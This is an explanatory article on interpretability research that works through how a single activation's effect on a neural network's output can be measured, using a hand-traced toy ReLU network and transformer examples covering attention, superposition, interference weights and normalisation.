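# How a single activation affects a neural network's output, and why the effect is hard to trace

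## What happens to a number inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps, most of them multiplications and additions. Large language models, image classifiers and programs that predict protein structures all work this way. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside the network. It starts from random values and adjusts them little by little until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the trained networks get from input to output.

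Halfway through a calculation, a neural network might produce the value 0.7 somewhere in one of its layers. A basic question is how much that value affected the final answer. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up the value and list every multiplication it enters. Determining its effect on the output is much harder, partly because the network's arithmetic spreads and mixes numbers, and partly because people mean at least three different things by "effect".

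### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Weights make up nearly all of the billions or trillions of parameters that companies cite when they describe the size of their models. The network computes new activations for each input.

The network computes its activations layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies every activation of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then puts the sum through a nonlinear function, meaning one whose graph is not a straight line. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the two steps as

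z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j  and  x_j = f(z_j)

Here the x_i are the activations of the previous layer, w_ji is the weight from unit i to unit j, b_j is the bias, and f is the nonlinear function. The weights of a layer form a matrix with one row for each receiving unit, and one matrix multiplication computes all the products and sums.

The simplest common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as f(z) = max(0, z). It turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Without a nonlinear f, a network with many layers could compute no more than a network with one. For example, if u = 2x and v = 3u + 1, then v = 6x + 1, and the same substitution would reduce a hundred layers of weighted sums to one. With ReLU between layers, a unit can be zero on some inputs and positive on others, so the network can apply different weighted sums to different inputs.

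The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for a value that comes straight out of a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. In a purely linear stretch of a network, one could rotate the whole list of activations and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing any output, so there is no particular reason for any single entry to have a meaning of its own. A nonlinear function applied to each entry removes that freedom, which makes individual neurons more likely to have their own meanings.

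### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output, y. We will trace a through the network.

p = max(0, a − b)
q = max(0, 3b − a)
r = max(0, 2p + q − 1)
s = max(0, p − 2q)
y = r + 4s

With a = 2 and b = 1, the calculation from input to output, which engineers call a forward pass, goes like this:

| Value | Weighted sum | Sum on this input | After ReLU |
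|---|---|---|---|
| p | a − b | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| q | 3b − a | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| r | 2p + q − 1 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| s | p − 2q | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| y | r + 4s | 2 + 0 = 2 | (no ReLU) |

The output is 2. Even in this small network, a affects y by several routes, because it enters the sum for p with a plus sign and the sum for q with a minus sign, and both p and q feed r and s. The sum for s was −1, which ReLU turned into 0, so the weight of 4 that joins s to the output added nothing, even though it is the largest weight in the network. On another input, that weight might dominate the result.

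The arithmetic would be the same if a and b were not inputs but two activations in the middle of a much larger network, with p, q, r, s and y as everything that comes after them. The effect of an activation in a language model is hard to trace for the same reasons as the effect of a, but a language model has thousands of neurons in a layer where this network has two.

### The same parts in a transformer

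Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one in an embedding matrix. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of describing the model, in which every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) likens the stream to a shared memory. The stream holds hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

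Each transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head computes a set of positive fractions that add up to 1, one for each token up to and including the current one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by its fraction and by a matrix, then adds the total to the current position's stream. Engineers call these fractions "attention weights", which can be confusing because they are activations that the model computes from each input, not weights fixed by training.

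The second part is the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; some papers write "feed-forward network"). It works on each position separately: it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Many models use a smoother curve than ReLU here. As Elhage and colleagues note, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Each neuron owns one row of the second matrix, and its activation sets how much of that row goes into the stream. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the layer's output is

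n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + n_3 w_3 + …

where the n's are the neurons' activations and the w's are fixed vectors. So the immediate consequence of a neuron's activation is easy to write down: it adds a known vector to a running total. But every later layer then works from the altered total.

The model also normalises the stream before each attention or MLP step to keep training stable. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's average from each number, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

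After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the next token is chosen using those probabilities. When researchers ask how an activation affected "the output" of a language model, they usually mean one logit or the gap between two. The gap is often the better measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. For example, subtracting the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris" shows which answer the model favours and by how much.

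### Slope, removal effect and contribution

"The effect of a on y" can refer to three quantities.

The slope is the rate at which the output y changes when a changes very slightly. To estimate it, we can raise a from 2 to 2.001, run the network again and divide the change in y by 0.001. Calculus gives the exact value, called the derivative or gradient, without rerunning the network.

The removal effect of an activation *a* is the network's original output minus its output when *a* is replaced with another value and the rest of the network runs with that replacement. Common replacements are zero, the average value of *a* over many inputs, and the value of *a* on a different input. Different replacements can give different effects, so the definition has to specify which one is used.

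An activation's contribution is its share of the output under a rule that divides the output among all the activations in a layer. The shares add up exactly to the output, or to the difference between the output and what the network gives for a chosen baseline, such as all zeros. This property is called conservation, or completeness.

Ancona and colleagues use a small example to show how much slope and contribution can differ. Suppose a model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the prediction if it goes into the second investment. Now suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Of the predicted $115,000, the first investment accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000, so ranking the investments by contribution reverses the order.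 Both rankings are correct, because slope measures the effect of an extra dollar and contribution measures how much of the total came from each investment. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two quantities also have different units. A slope is in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is in units of output.

In that example, removing an investment lowers the total by exactly its contribution, because the model only multiplies by constants and adds. A single nonlinear function can make the removal effect differ from the contribution. Suppose the output is max(0, u + v − 1), with u and v both equal to 1. The output is then 1, and setting either input to zero reduces it to 0. Each input therefore has a removal effect of 1, and the two effects sum to 2, twice the output. Under a rule with conservation, the contributions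 must sum to 1. The rule might assign half to each input, which is sensible given the symmetry, but that value comes from the rule and can't be measured by zeroing u or v.

The slope can also be a poor measure of how much removing a number would change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, but replacing the 2 with 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

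These cases are constructed, but Ancona and colleagues proved a general result. They examined four gradient-based methods and a fifth that removes one input at a time, and asked when the scores for any group of inputs would sum to the change caused by removing the whole group. For all five methods, this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the methods give identical scores. This is because a single number for each input can't capture the effects of inputs in combination.

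*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score a model's inputs, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which method is correct is usually an ill-posed question, since each rests on its own assumptions. That is fair for contributions, which depend on a chosen sharing rule, but it applies less to the removal effect and the slope. Once someone has specified the output and the replacement value, the removal effect is a fact about the network that anyone can check by running it, and so is the slope at a given input, wherever the function has one.

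*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a rule from game theory for dividing up credit for an output, on units that a second, separately trained network had extracted from a model's activations. The SHAP scores often disagreed with the measured causal effects, and most of the links between them were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A statement such as "this neuron was important for the answer" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which quantity it refers to, such as an attribution score or a measured causal effect.

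### Every step known, the whole not understood

The effect of a single number is hard to trace even though researchers have complete data about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers know a network's weights and architecture, and can measure every value exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any number at any point. They compare this to a biologist who knew the precise reactions in every cell of the body. A neuroscientist, by contrast, can record only some of the cells in a living brain, with noise, and can rarely repeat an experiment under identical conditions. Interpretability researchers already have the equations, which physicists have to look for, and run experiments to learn what those equations do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*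 (2025) that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work. When developers look inside, he reported, they find "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network to a compiled program, the machine instructions that remain once the programmer's source code and variable names are gone. The weights correspond to the instructions and the activations to the contents of memory. A reader can't interpret an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them. Similarly, a reader can tell from the first line of the small network above that p is positive exactly when a exceeds b, but not whether that amounts to detecting a plural noun or the edge of a wheel.

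Researchers have recently disagreed about how opaque large models are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a long essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Its working hypothesis is that most individual neurons in modern models have one recognisable job, and that the field misread early evidence to the contrary. Reactions varied widely. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings are understood.

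Even if Cammarata is right, we still need to explain how a single activation affects the output. One neuron in the essay responds to text about the Titanic, so a researcher can predict which inputs will raise its activation. But how much that activation changes a particular logit on a particular input depends on all the weights and activations downstream of it.

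## Matrix multiplication: one activation spreads over many routes

A network that only multiplied by matrices would be easy to trace, because its layers would "collapse" into one, in the words of the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024). If h = W_1 x and y = W_2 h, then y = (W_2 W_1)x, and the product W_2 W_1 is the same for every input.

Taking the ReLUs out of the small network with inputs a and b shows what the collapse does. The first layer is then p = a − b and q = 3b − a. Substituting these into the second layer gives r = a + b − 1 and s = 3a − 7b, and the output becomes

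y = 13a − 27b − 1

The effect of a is now the same on every input. Its slope is always 13, and replacing a = 2 with zero always lowers y by 26, whatever the value of b. The number 13 is a total over four routes, though. The strength of each route is the product of the weights along it:

| Route | Weights | Product |
|---|---|---|
| a → p → r → y | 1 × 2 × 1 | 2 |
| a → q → r → y | −1 × 1 × 1 | −1 |
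| a → p → s → y | 1 × 1 × 4 | 4 |
| a → q → s → y | −1 × −2 × 4 | 8 |

The strongest route has two negative weights, so raising a lowers q, which raises s. The route through q and r has the opposite sign from the other three, so cutting it would increase the effect of a from 13 to 14. Routes can also cancel completely. If the weight from s to y were −1/3 instead of 4, the four products would be 2, −1, −1/3 and −2/3, which add up to zero. Changing a would then have no effect on y, even though a signal would still pass along every route.

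### Counting the routes in a real network

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A route from one neuron in the first layer can go through any one of the 14,336 neurons in each of the next 31 layers. That makes 14,336³¹ routes, or about 10¹²⁹, not counting the routes that attention adds.

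*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) counts the routes from input pixels to output scores in several image classifiers. ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters, has 2.64 × 10¹³⁶ routes. VGG-16 has more than five times as many parameters but only 5.89 × 10⁵⁴ routes, because it has far fewer layers and each extra layer multiplies the count.

A single run of the network can count these routes, even though there are too many to list. Lebeurrier and colleagues did this by setting every parameter to 1, so that each route added 1 to the output. The same method works on the small example. If every weight is 1, there are no biases, a = 1 and b = 0, then p and q are both 1, r and s are both 2, and y is 4, which is the number of routes from a.

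The true total is just as quick to compute by working backward from the output. In the network without ReLUs, y changes by 1 for each unit of r and by 4 for each unit of s. One unit of p changes y by 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6, and one unit of q changes it by 1 × 1 − 2 × 4 = −7. Since a unit of a raises p by 1 and lowers q by 1, it changes y by 6 + 7 = 13. At each neuron, this calculation combines the effects of all routes from there to the output into one number, so the work grows with the number of weights, even though the number of routes grows exponentially with depth.

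Merging the routes also discards the information needed to explain a's effect. The −7 for q doesn't show that it came from +1 and −8. Explaining the effect would require going back to the separate routes, and looking at only the strongest few wouldn't be enough, because others may cancel them.

Lebeurrier and colleagues show that with ReLU restored, the network's output is also a sum over routes. Each route counts in full if every neuron on it is active and not at all otherwise, so the input determines which routes count.

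### Multiplying out the residual stream

In a transformer, the residual stream also lets a signal skip layers. Adding this option to the 14,336 already available at each layer would raise the total number of routes in Llama by only about 0.2 per cent. But some of the added routes are very short, which makes them much easier to study.

Elhage and colleagues used these skips to rewrite a transformer as a sum, a method they call the path expansion trick. For a model with two layers, both linear, the logits are

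U(I + L_2)(I + L_1)E t

Here t stands for the input tokens, E is the embedding matrix, L_1 and L_2 are the matrices for what the layers add, and U is the unembedding matrix. The identity matrix I represents the stream carrying on unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

UE t + UL_1E t + UL_2E t + UL_2L_1E t

The first term skips both layers, the next two each pass through one layer, and the last passes through both. Each additional layer doubles the number of terms.

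To make the layers linear, Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers without MLP layers, ignored normalisation and treated the attention fractions as fixed. The direct term, UE t, can then reflect only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A term with one attention head links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Even this simple form is too big to read in full, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the expanded matrix for one head has about 2.5 billion entries.

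The researchers also tested whether the longer routes mattered in a two-layer model. They ran the model repeatedly with saved head outputs, which let them limit how many heads a signal could pass through, and compared the quality of the predictions. Routes through two heads made little difference, although they suspected these routes would matter more in larger models. The test held the attention fractions fixed, so it left out cases in which one head changes where another attends. Such cases were important in this model, and a corrected diagram later showed more of them than the original had.

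The method does not extend to MLP layers because their nonlinear function prevents multiplying out the brackets. These layers contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Five years earlier, the image researchers Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) had taken a similar approach in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They described a residual network with n modules as a collection of 2ⁿ routes, each of which enters or skips each module. Their main test network had 54 modules, and more than 95 per cent of its routes passed through 19 to 35 of them. They sampled routes of each length and measured the gradient that reached the input. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the route. After allowing for the number of routes of each length, they found that almost all the gradient came from routes of 5 to 17 modules,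 which make up 0.45 per cent of all routes.

Two further experiments supported this. Deleting a single module from the trained network removes half of its routes, but in most cases it barely changed the accuracy. Deleting any layer from a VGG network, which has no skips, reduced accuracy to chance. Veit and colleagues also trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen modules at a time, to keep the routes short. Its error rate was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for normal training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

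These results give some support for ignoring long routes, but they concern gradients in image classifiers during training. Gradients split exactly into one part per route, but outputs do not, because a nonlinear module acts on the sum of its inputs and the result does not divide neatly by route. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes later attempts to give the idea a firmer mathematical basis.

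### Virtual weights

The shortest route between neurons in two layers runs through the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. A later neuron multiplies the stream by its own fixed vector of input weights, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The virtual weight between the two neurons is the dot product of these two vectors. For example, suppose the stream has three numbers, the first neuron's output vector is (1, 2, 0) and the second neuron's input weights are (3, −1, 4). The virtual weight is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1, so an activation of 5 in the first neuron adds 5 to the second neuron's sum. In a real model, normalisation rescales this amount by a factor that depends on the input. The virtual weight leaves out any effect that passes through the layers in between.

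Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, with at least one virtual weight for each pair. The model has only 8 billion parameters, so training can't set all these virtual weights independently. They all have to pass through a stream of 4,096 numbers. In an extreme case described in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a linear network with a single neuron in its middle layer reduces the whole input to one number, so it can represent only a tiny subset of the possible matrices. Llama's stream is much wider, but many neurons share it. Elhage and colleagues point out that by the middle of a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

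A stream with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If more neurons than that write to it, some of their write directions must overlap, so a later neuron that reads one of them will also pick up a little of any that overlap it.

### Superposition and interference

Many interpretability researchers think concepts are crowded together in the same way. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. The features can't all be at right angles to each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

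For example, a stream of two numbers can represent three features if each feature has a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two. To read the first feature, a later neuron takes the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction. The result is 1 when only the first feature is present and −0.5 when only the second is. The −0.5 is interference, which becomes zero if the neuron uses ReLU. But when both features are present, the result is 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

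*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that when features often occur together, a network can arrange them so that the interference between them strengthens the signal.

Superposition happens in some networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits a 2022 study of toy networks with showing this directly. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and researchers dispute whether it explains why many neurons are hard to interpret.

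Features that share a stream also have virtual weights between them, even if they are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these unwanted connections in a network that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but the trained network also had virtual weights between different features. They then trained a second network from another random start. The weights from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both networks, but the weights between different features in one network did not predict those in the other. This is what one would expect if the weights between different features were by-products of how each network happened to pack its features.

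Throwing away small weights does not reliably remove interference, because interference weights are not always small. In a more elaborate toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped heavily in size. The researchers had to choose the set-up carefully to get realistic behaviour, and that behaviour disappeared when they trained the network to convergence. They described the whole note as very preliminary.

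Olah and colleagues also discussed whether researchers could ignore interference weights. Ignoring them may make sense when studying what a network has learned to do, although they were not fully convinced that this would be safe. It is harder to justify when tracing one activation on one input, because an interference weight is a real connection, and if it changes the output on that input, it is part of the activation's effect.

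### Measuring interference in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model had one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. It had no normalisation, which kept the virtual weights exact. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a separately trained substitute with 4,096 learned features, and included its errors as a correction. They wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that determine attention. The original model had 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded version had about 331 million weights.

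Some of these weights are odd. When the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", it correctly predicts that the next token is "E", but the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", straight to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The whole direct route, from the current token and its position, scores " Mrs" highest, the attention route scores "ely" highest, and the MLP route scores "ATION" highest. All three routes give "E" a fairly high score, though none ranks it first, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds them up.

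To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. For a virtual weight w that leads to a logit, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation at the start of the connection, p is the probability that the model gives to the token at the end of it, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. If the model already considers a token almost impossible whenever s is active, then p(1 − p) is close to zero and even a large weight has little effect. That was the case for "utions". Its weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

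The second measure, helpfulness, is the average increase in the model's prediction error when the weight is removed. A weight is harmful if its helpfulness is negative, meaning that the model predicts better without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, the weight to "T" came first and the weight to "E" second. Both are sensible continuations in capital letters.

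A weight's size was sometimes a good guide to whether it was helpful. For example, one feature responded to Chinese text, and its largest weights connected it to the tokens that make up Chinese characters and punctuation. Across the whole model, though, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness separated them better. In every group of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, although the two kinds were still mixed together in the middle of the range.

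The model also had a feature that responded to line breaks in code. A token's position in the text reached this feature by two routes, directly and through attention, and the two nearly cancelled. When one input rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99, so their sum stayed roughly constant. The feature's largest positive weights from the model's inputs came from position, so looking only at the direct virtual weights would wrongly suggest that position mattered a great deal.

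Turner and colleagues then tried to remove the interference. Deleting the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights increased the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), compared with a total error of about 3.4 nats. Deleting 85 per cent increased it by about 0.07 nats. But the remaining 15 per cent of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, many times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers cut the expanded model down to roughly the original number of parameters, it performed much worse.

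Better ways of choosing which weights to delete would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half had positive average helpfulness, and tens of per cent were still helpful after the researchers excluded weights whose helpfulness they could not distinguish from zero. The prospects are better under a looser standard, since the researchers estimated that 2.4 per cent of the weights could account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but this estimate might miss some effects of removing many weights together.

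Both measures also require too much computation to calculate for every weight in the largest models. Turner and colleagues suspect the main obstacle is their choice of units. The same calculation might need far fewer connections if they described it in terms of languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens.

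## Activation functions, attention and normalisation: the effect depends on everything else

With the ReLUs back in the small network, a no longer has a single slope of 13. Each ReLU acts as a gate that is open when its sum is positive. If b stays at 1 while a rises, gates open and close along the way, and the slope of y changes each time:

| Range of a (with b = 1) | Neurons that are on | Output | Slope | Products of the open routes |
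|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | q, r | 2 − a | −1 | −1 |
| 1 to 7/3 | p, q, r | a | 1 | 2 − 1 |
| 7/3 to 3 | p, q, r, s | 13a − 28 | 13 | 2 − 1 + 4 + 8 |
| above 3 | p, r, s | 6a − 7 | 6 | 2 + 4 |

The weights and the product for each route are the same in every row. Only the set of open routes differs. The earlier slope of 13 applies between 7/3 and 3, the only interval where all four neurons are on.

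The slope also depends on b. When a is 2, the slope is 1 if b is 1 and 6 if b is 0. Lowering b from 1 to 0 makes the sum for q negative, which closes both routes through q, and makes the sum for s positive, which opens the route from p through s.

Removal effects are no steadier. With a = 2 and b = 1, the output is 2. Replacing a with 0 also gives 2, so the removal effect is zero, even though the slope at a = 2 is 1. This happens because the output falls to 1 and then climbs back to 2 as a goes from 2 to 0. Replacing a with 1 gives an output of 1, and replacing it with 3 gives 11, whereas extrapolating from the slope at a = 2 would give 3.

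Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping Into the Black Box*, writes a ReLU network as a chain of matrices:

output = G_L W_L … G_2 W_2 G_1 W_1 x

The W's are the weight matrices, with the biases folded in. Each G is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in the layer that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. For any one input the G's are fixed, so the product multiplies out to a single matrix, just as it would without ReLUs. But another input can have different G's and therefore a different matrix.

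### Linear regions

A ReLU network therefore divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the function is linear. For the small network, the regions are areas of a plane with a on one axis and b on the other. Four neurons could form 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns, but inputs a and b can produce only nine of them. Three of the nine give y = 0 and occupy adjacent areas, so they form a single linear region, and the network has seven regions in total.

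A ReLU network with N neurons can have at most 2ᴺ regions. Montúfar and colleagues proved that the number of regions in a deep network can grow exponentially with depth. Their construction folds the input. Two neurons can compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The inputs 0.3 and 1.7 both produce 0.3, so later layers process them identically, and any bend that a later layer adds appears twice. Another fold in the next layer doubles the number of copies again.

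With d inputs and L layers of n neurons each, where n is a multiple of d, folding can produce at least

(n/d)^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For two inputs and ten layers of 20 neurons, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁰. A single layer with the same 200 neurons can produce at most 20,101.

Ordinary networks fall far short of these numbers, which require carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took a small network whose output zigzags exponentially many times and found that adding modest random noise to its weights and biases removed most of the zigzags. They also proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. To see whether training changed this, they trained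 several networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and counted the regions along lines through the space of images. The count started at about one region per neuron, dipped early in training and then recovered, staying close to its initial value throughout.

In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices. They found roughly N²/2 regions for N neurons, whatever the depth, or about 20,000 for the 200-neuron network above. The count stayed low even when the networks had to memorise random labels, where more regions should help. Their explanation is that a network gets many regions only if its neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves, which requires large or finely coordinated slopes that training rarely finds.

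"Few" needs some qualification, because the bound in that paper grows as the number of neurons, N, raised to the power of the number of inputs. A digit image has 784 pixels, and for a network with fewer than 784 neurons the bound goes back to 2ᴺ per unit of volume. But varying one activation while holding the rest of its layer fixed means moving along a line, where the lower count applies, with very roughly one change of slope for each neuron downstream. In the digit networks, the distance from a typical input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, so the slope at a point is exact over a shorter distance in a larger network.

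Researchers have more recently studied what determines the number and arrangement of regions. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, listed every region of small trained networks within a bounded set of inputs. When they made the task harder by adding randomly labelled examples, the trained networks could end up with far fewer regions, and in the hardest cases often failed to separate the classes at all. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) links a low density of regions to networks that learn low-dimensional representations. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the network's width or depth. In their experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than empty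 ones.

All of this concerns fully connected ReLU networks, most of them small. Transformers have smooth activation functions, so separate linear regions describe them only approximately, as Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) note in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*.

### Smooth and gated units

GPT-2, an early language model that researchers still use for many experiments, has a smooth function called GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies a neuron's sum z by the probability that a standard normal random variable is less than z. A large positive sum passes almost unchanged, a large negative one becomes almost zero, and a sum near zero passes in part. A gate can therefore be partly open, and the slope changes continuously instead of jumping when the sum crosses zero, as it does with ReLU.

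Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated unit called SwiGLU, which multiplies two signals together. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, which produce two sums from the same stream, g and u. Its activation is

n = swish(g) × u,  where swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish is another smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and it never falls below about −0.28.

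A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector to the stream or add nothing, whereas a SwiGLU neuron can also subtract it. If g = 3, swish(g) is about 2.86, so the neuron's activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. If the neuron's output vector raises the logit for "Paris", the neuron raises that logit in the first case and lowers it in the second, even though the gate value is the same.

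The effect of changing either signal also depends on the value of the other. If swish(g) is near zero, even a large change in u has almost no effect. An earlier activation usually contributes to both g and u, so its effect can grow faster than its size. For example, if g and u both equal a number x from the stream, doubling x from 5 to 10 raises the neuron's activation from about 25 to about 100.

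### Attention: what a head copies and where it looks

Attention multiplies activations together too. Each head turns the stream at every position into a query, a key and a value, using a separate matrix for each. To decide how much the current position should take from an earlier one, the head computes a score, which is the dot product of the current position's query and the earlier position's key, divided by a fixed constant. Softmax then converts the scores for all available positions into fractions:

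fraction for position j = e^(score j) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + …)

The head copies the values in these proportions.

An activation can change the value at its position, and so what an attention head copies from there. If the attention fractions stay fixed, tracing this effect takes only matrix multiplication, which is why Elhage and colleagues fixed them when they multiplied out the residual stream. But an activation can also change the fractions themselves. Through the key, it changes how much attention its position receives from itself and every later position. Through the query, it changes how its position distributes its own attention. Both effects go through softmax, which makes the fractions add up to 1, so raising one position's score reduces the attention to all the others.

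For example, suppose a head chooses among three positions, and an activation at position 3 changes that position's key so that its score rises from 0 to 2:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraction before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Score after | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fraction after | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Position 1 loses more than a third of its share of the attention, although its score stays the same. If the values are 10, 0 and −10, the head's output falls from about 5.8 to 0, even though no value has changed.

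The size of such an effect depends on the competing scores. Raising the third score from 0 to 2 added 0.33 to its fraction, but raising it from 8 to 10 would add only about 0.003, because position 3 would already receive almost all of the head's attention. An activation might therefore have a large effect in one sentence and almost none in another that contains a stronger match for the same query.

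An activation can change both the attention weight on its position, through the key, and the value at that position. Part of the resulting change in the output is then the product of these two changes, which neither would produce alone. When a position attends to itself, the activation enters the score through both the query and the key, so the score contains a term proportional to the activation's square.

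### Normalisation: a divisor that every activation shares

After normalisation, each number in the stream at one position depends on all the others at that position. For example, under RMSNorm, the stream (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 2.5 and becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). If a neuron adds 12 to the third number, the root mean square rises to 6.5, and the first two normalised numbers fall to 0.46 and 0.62, even though the neuron added nothing to either of them.

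This can change the output even if no later matrix uses the third number. If this is the last layer and the unembedding matrix gives the third number no weight, the neuron adds nothing to any logit directly, but all the logits shrink to 38 per cent of their former size. If only two tokens are in contention and their logits differ by 4 before the neuron acts, the more likely token has a probability of 98 per cent. Afterwards, the gap is about 1.5 and that token's probability is 82 per cent.

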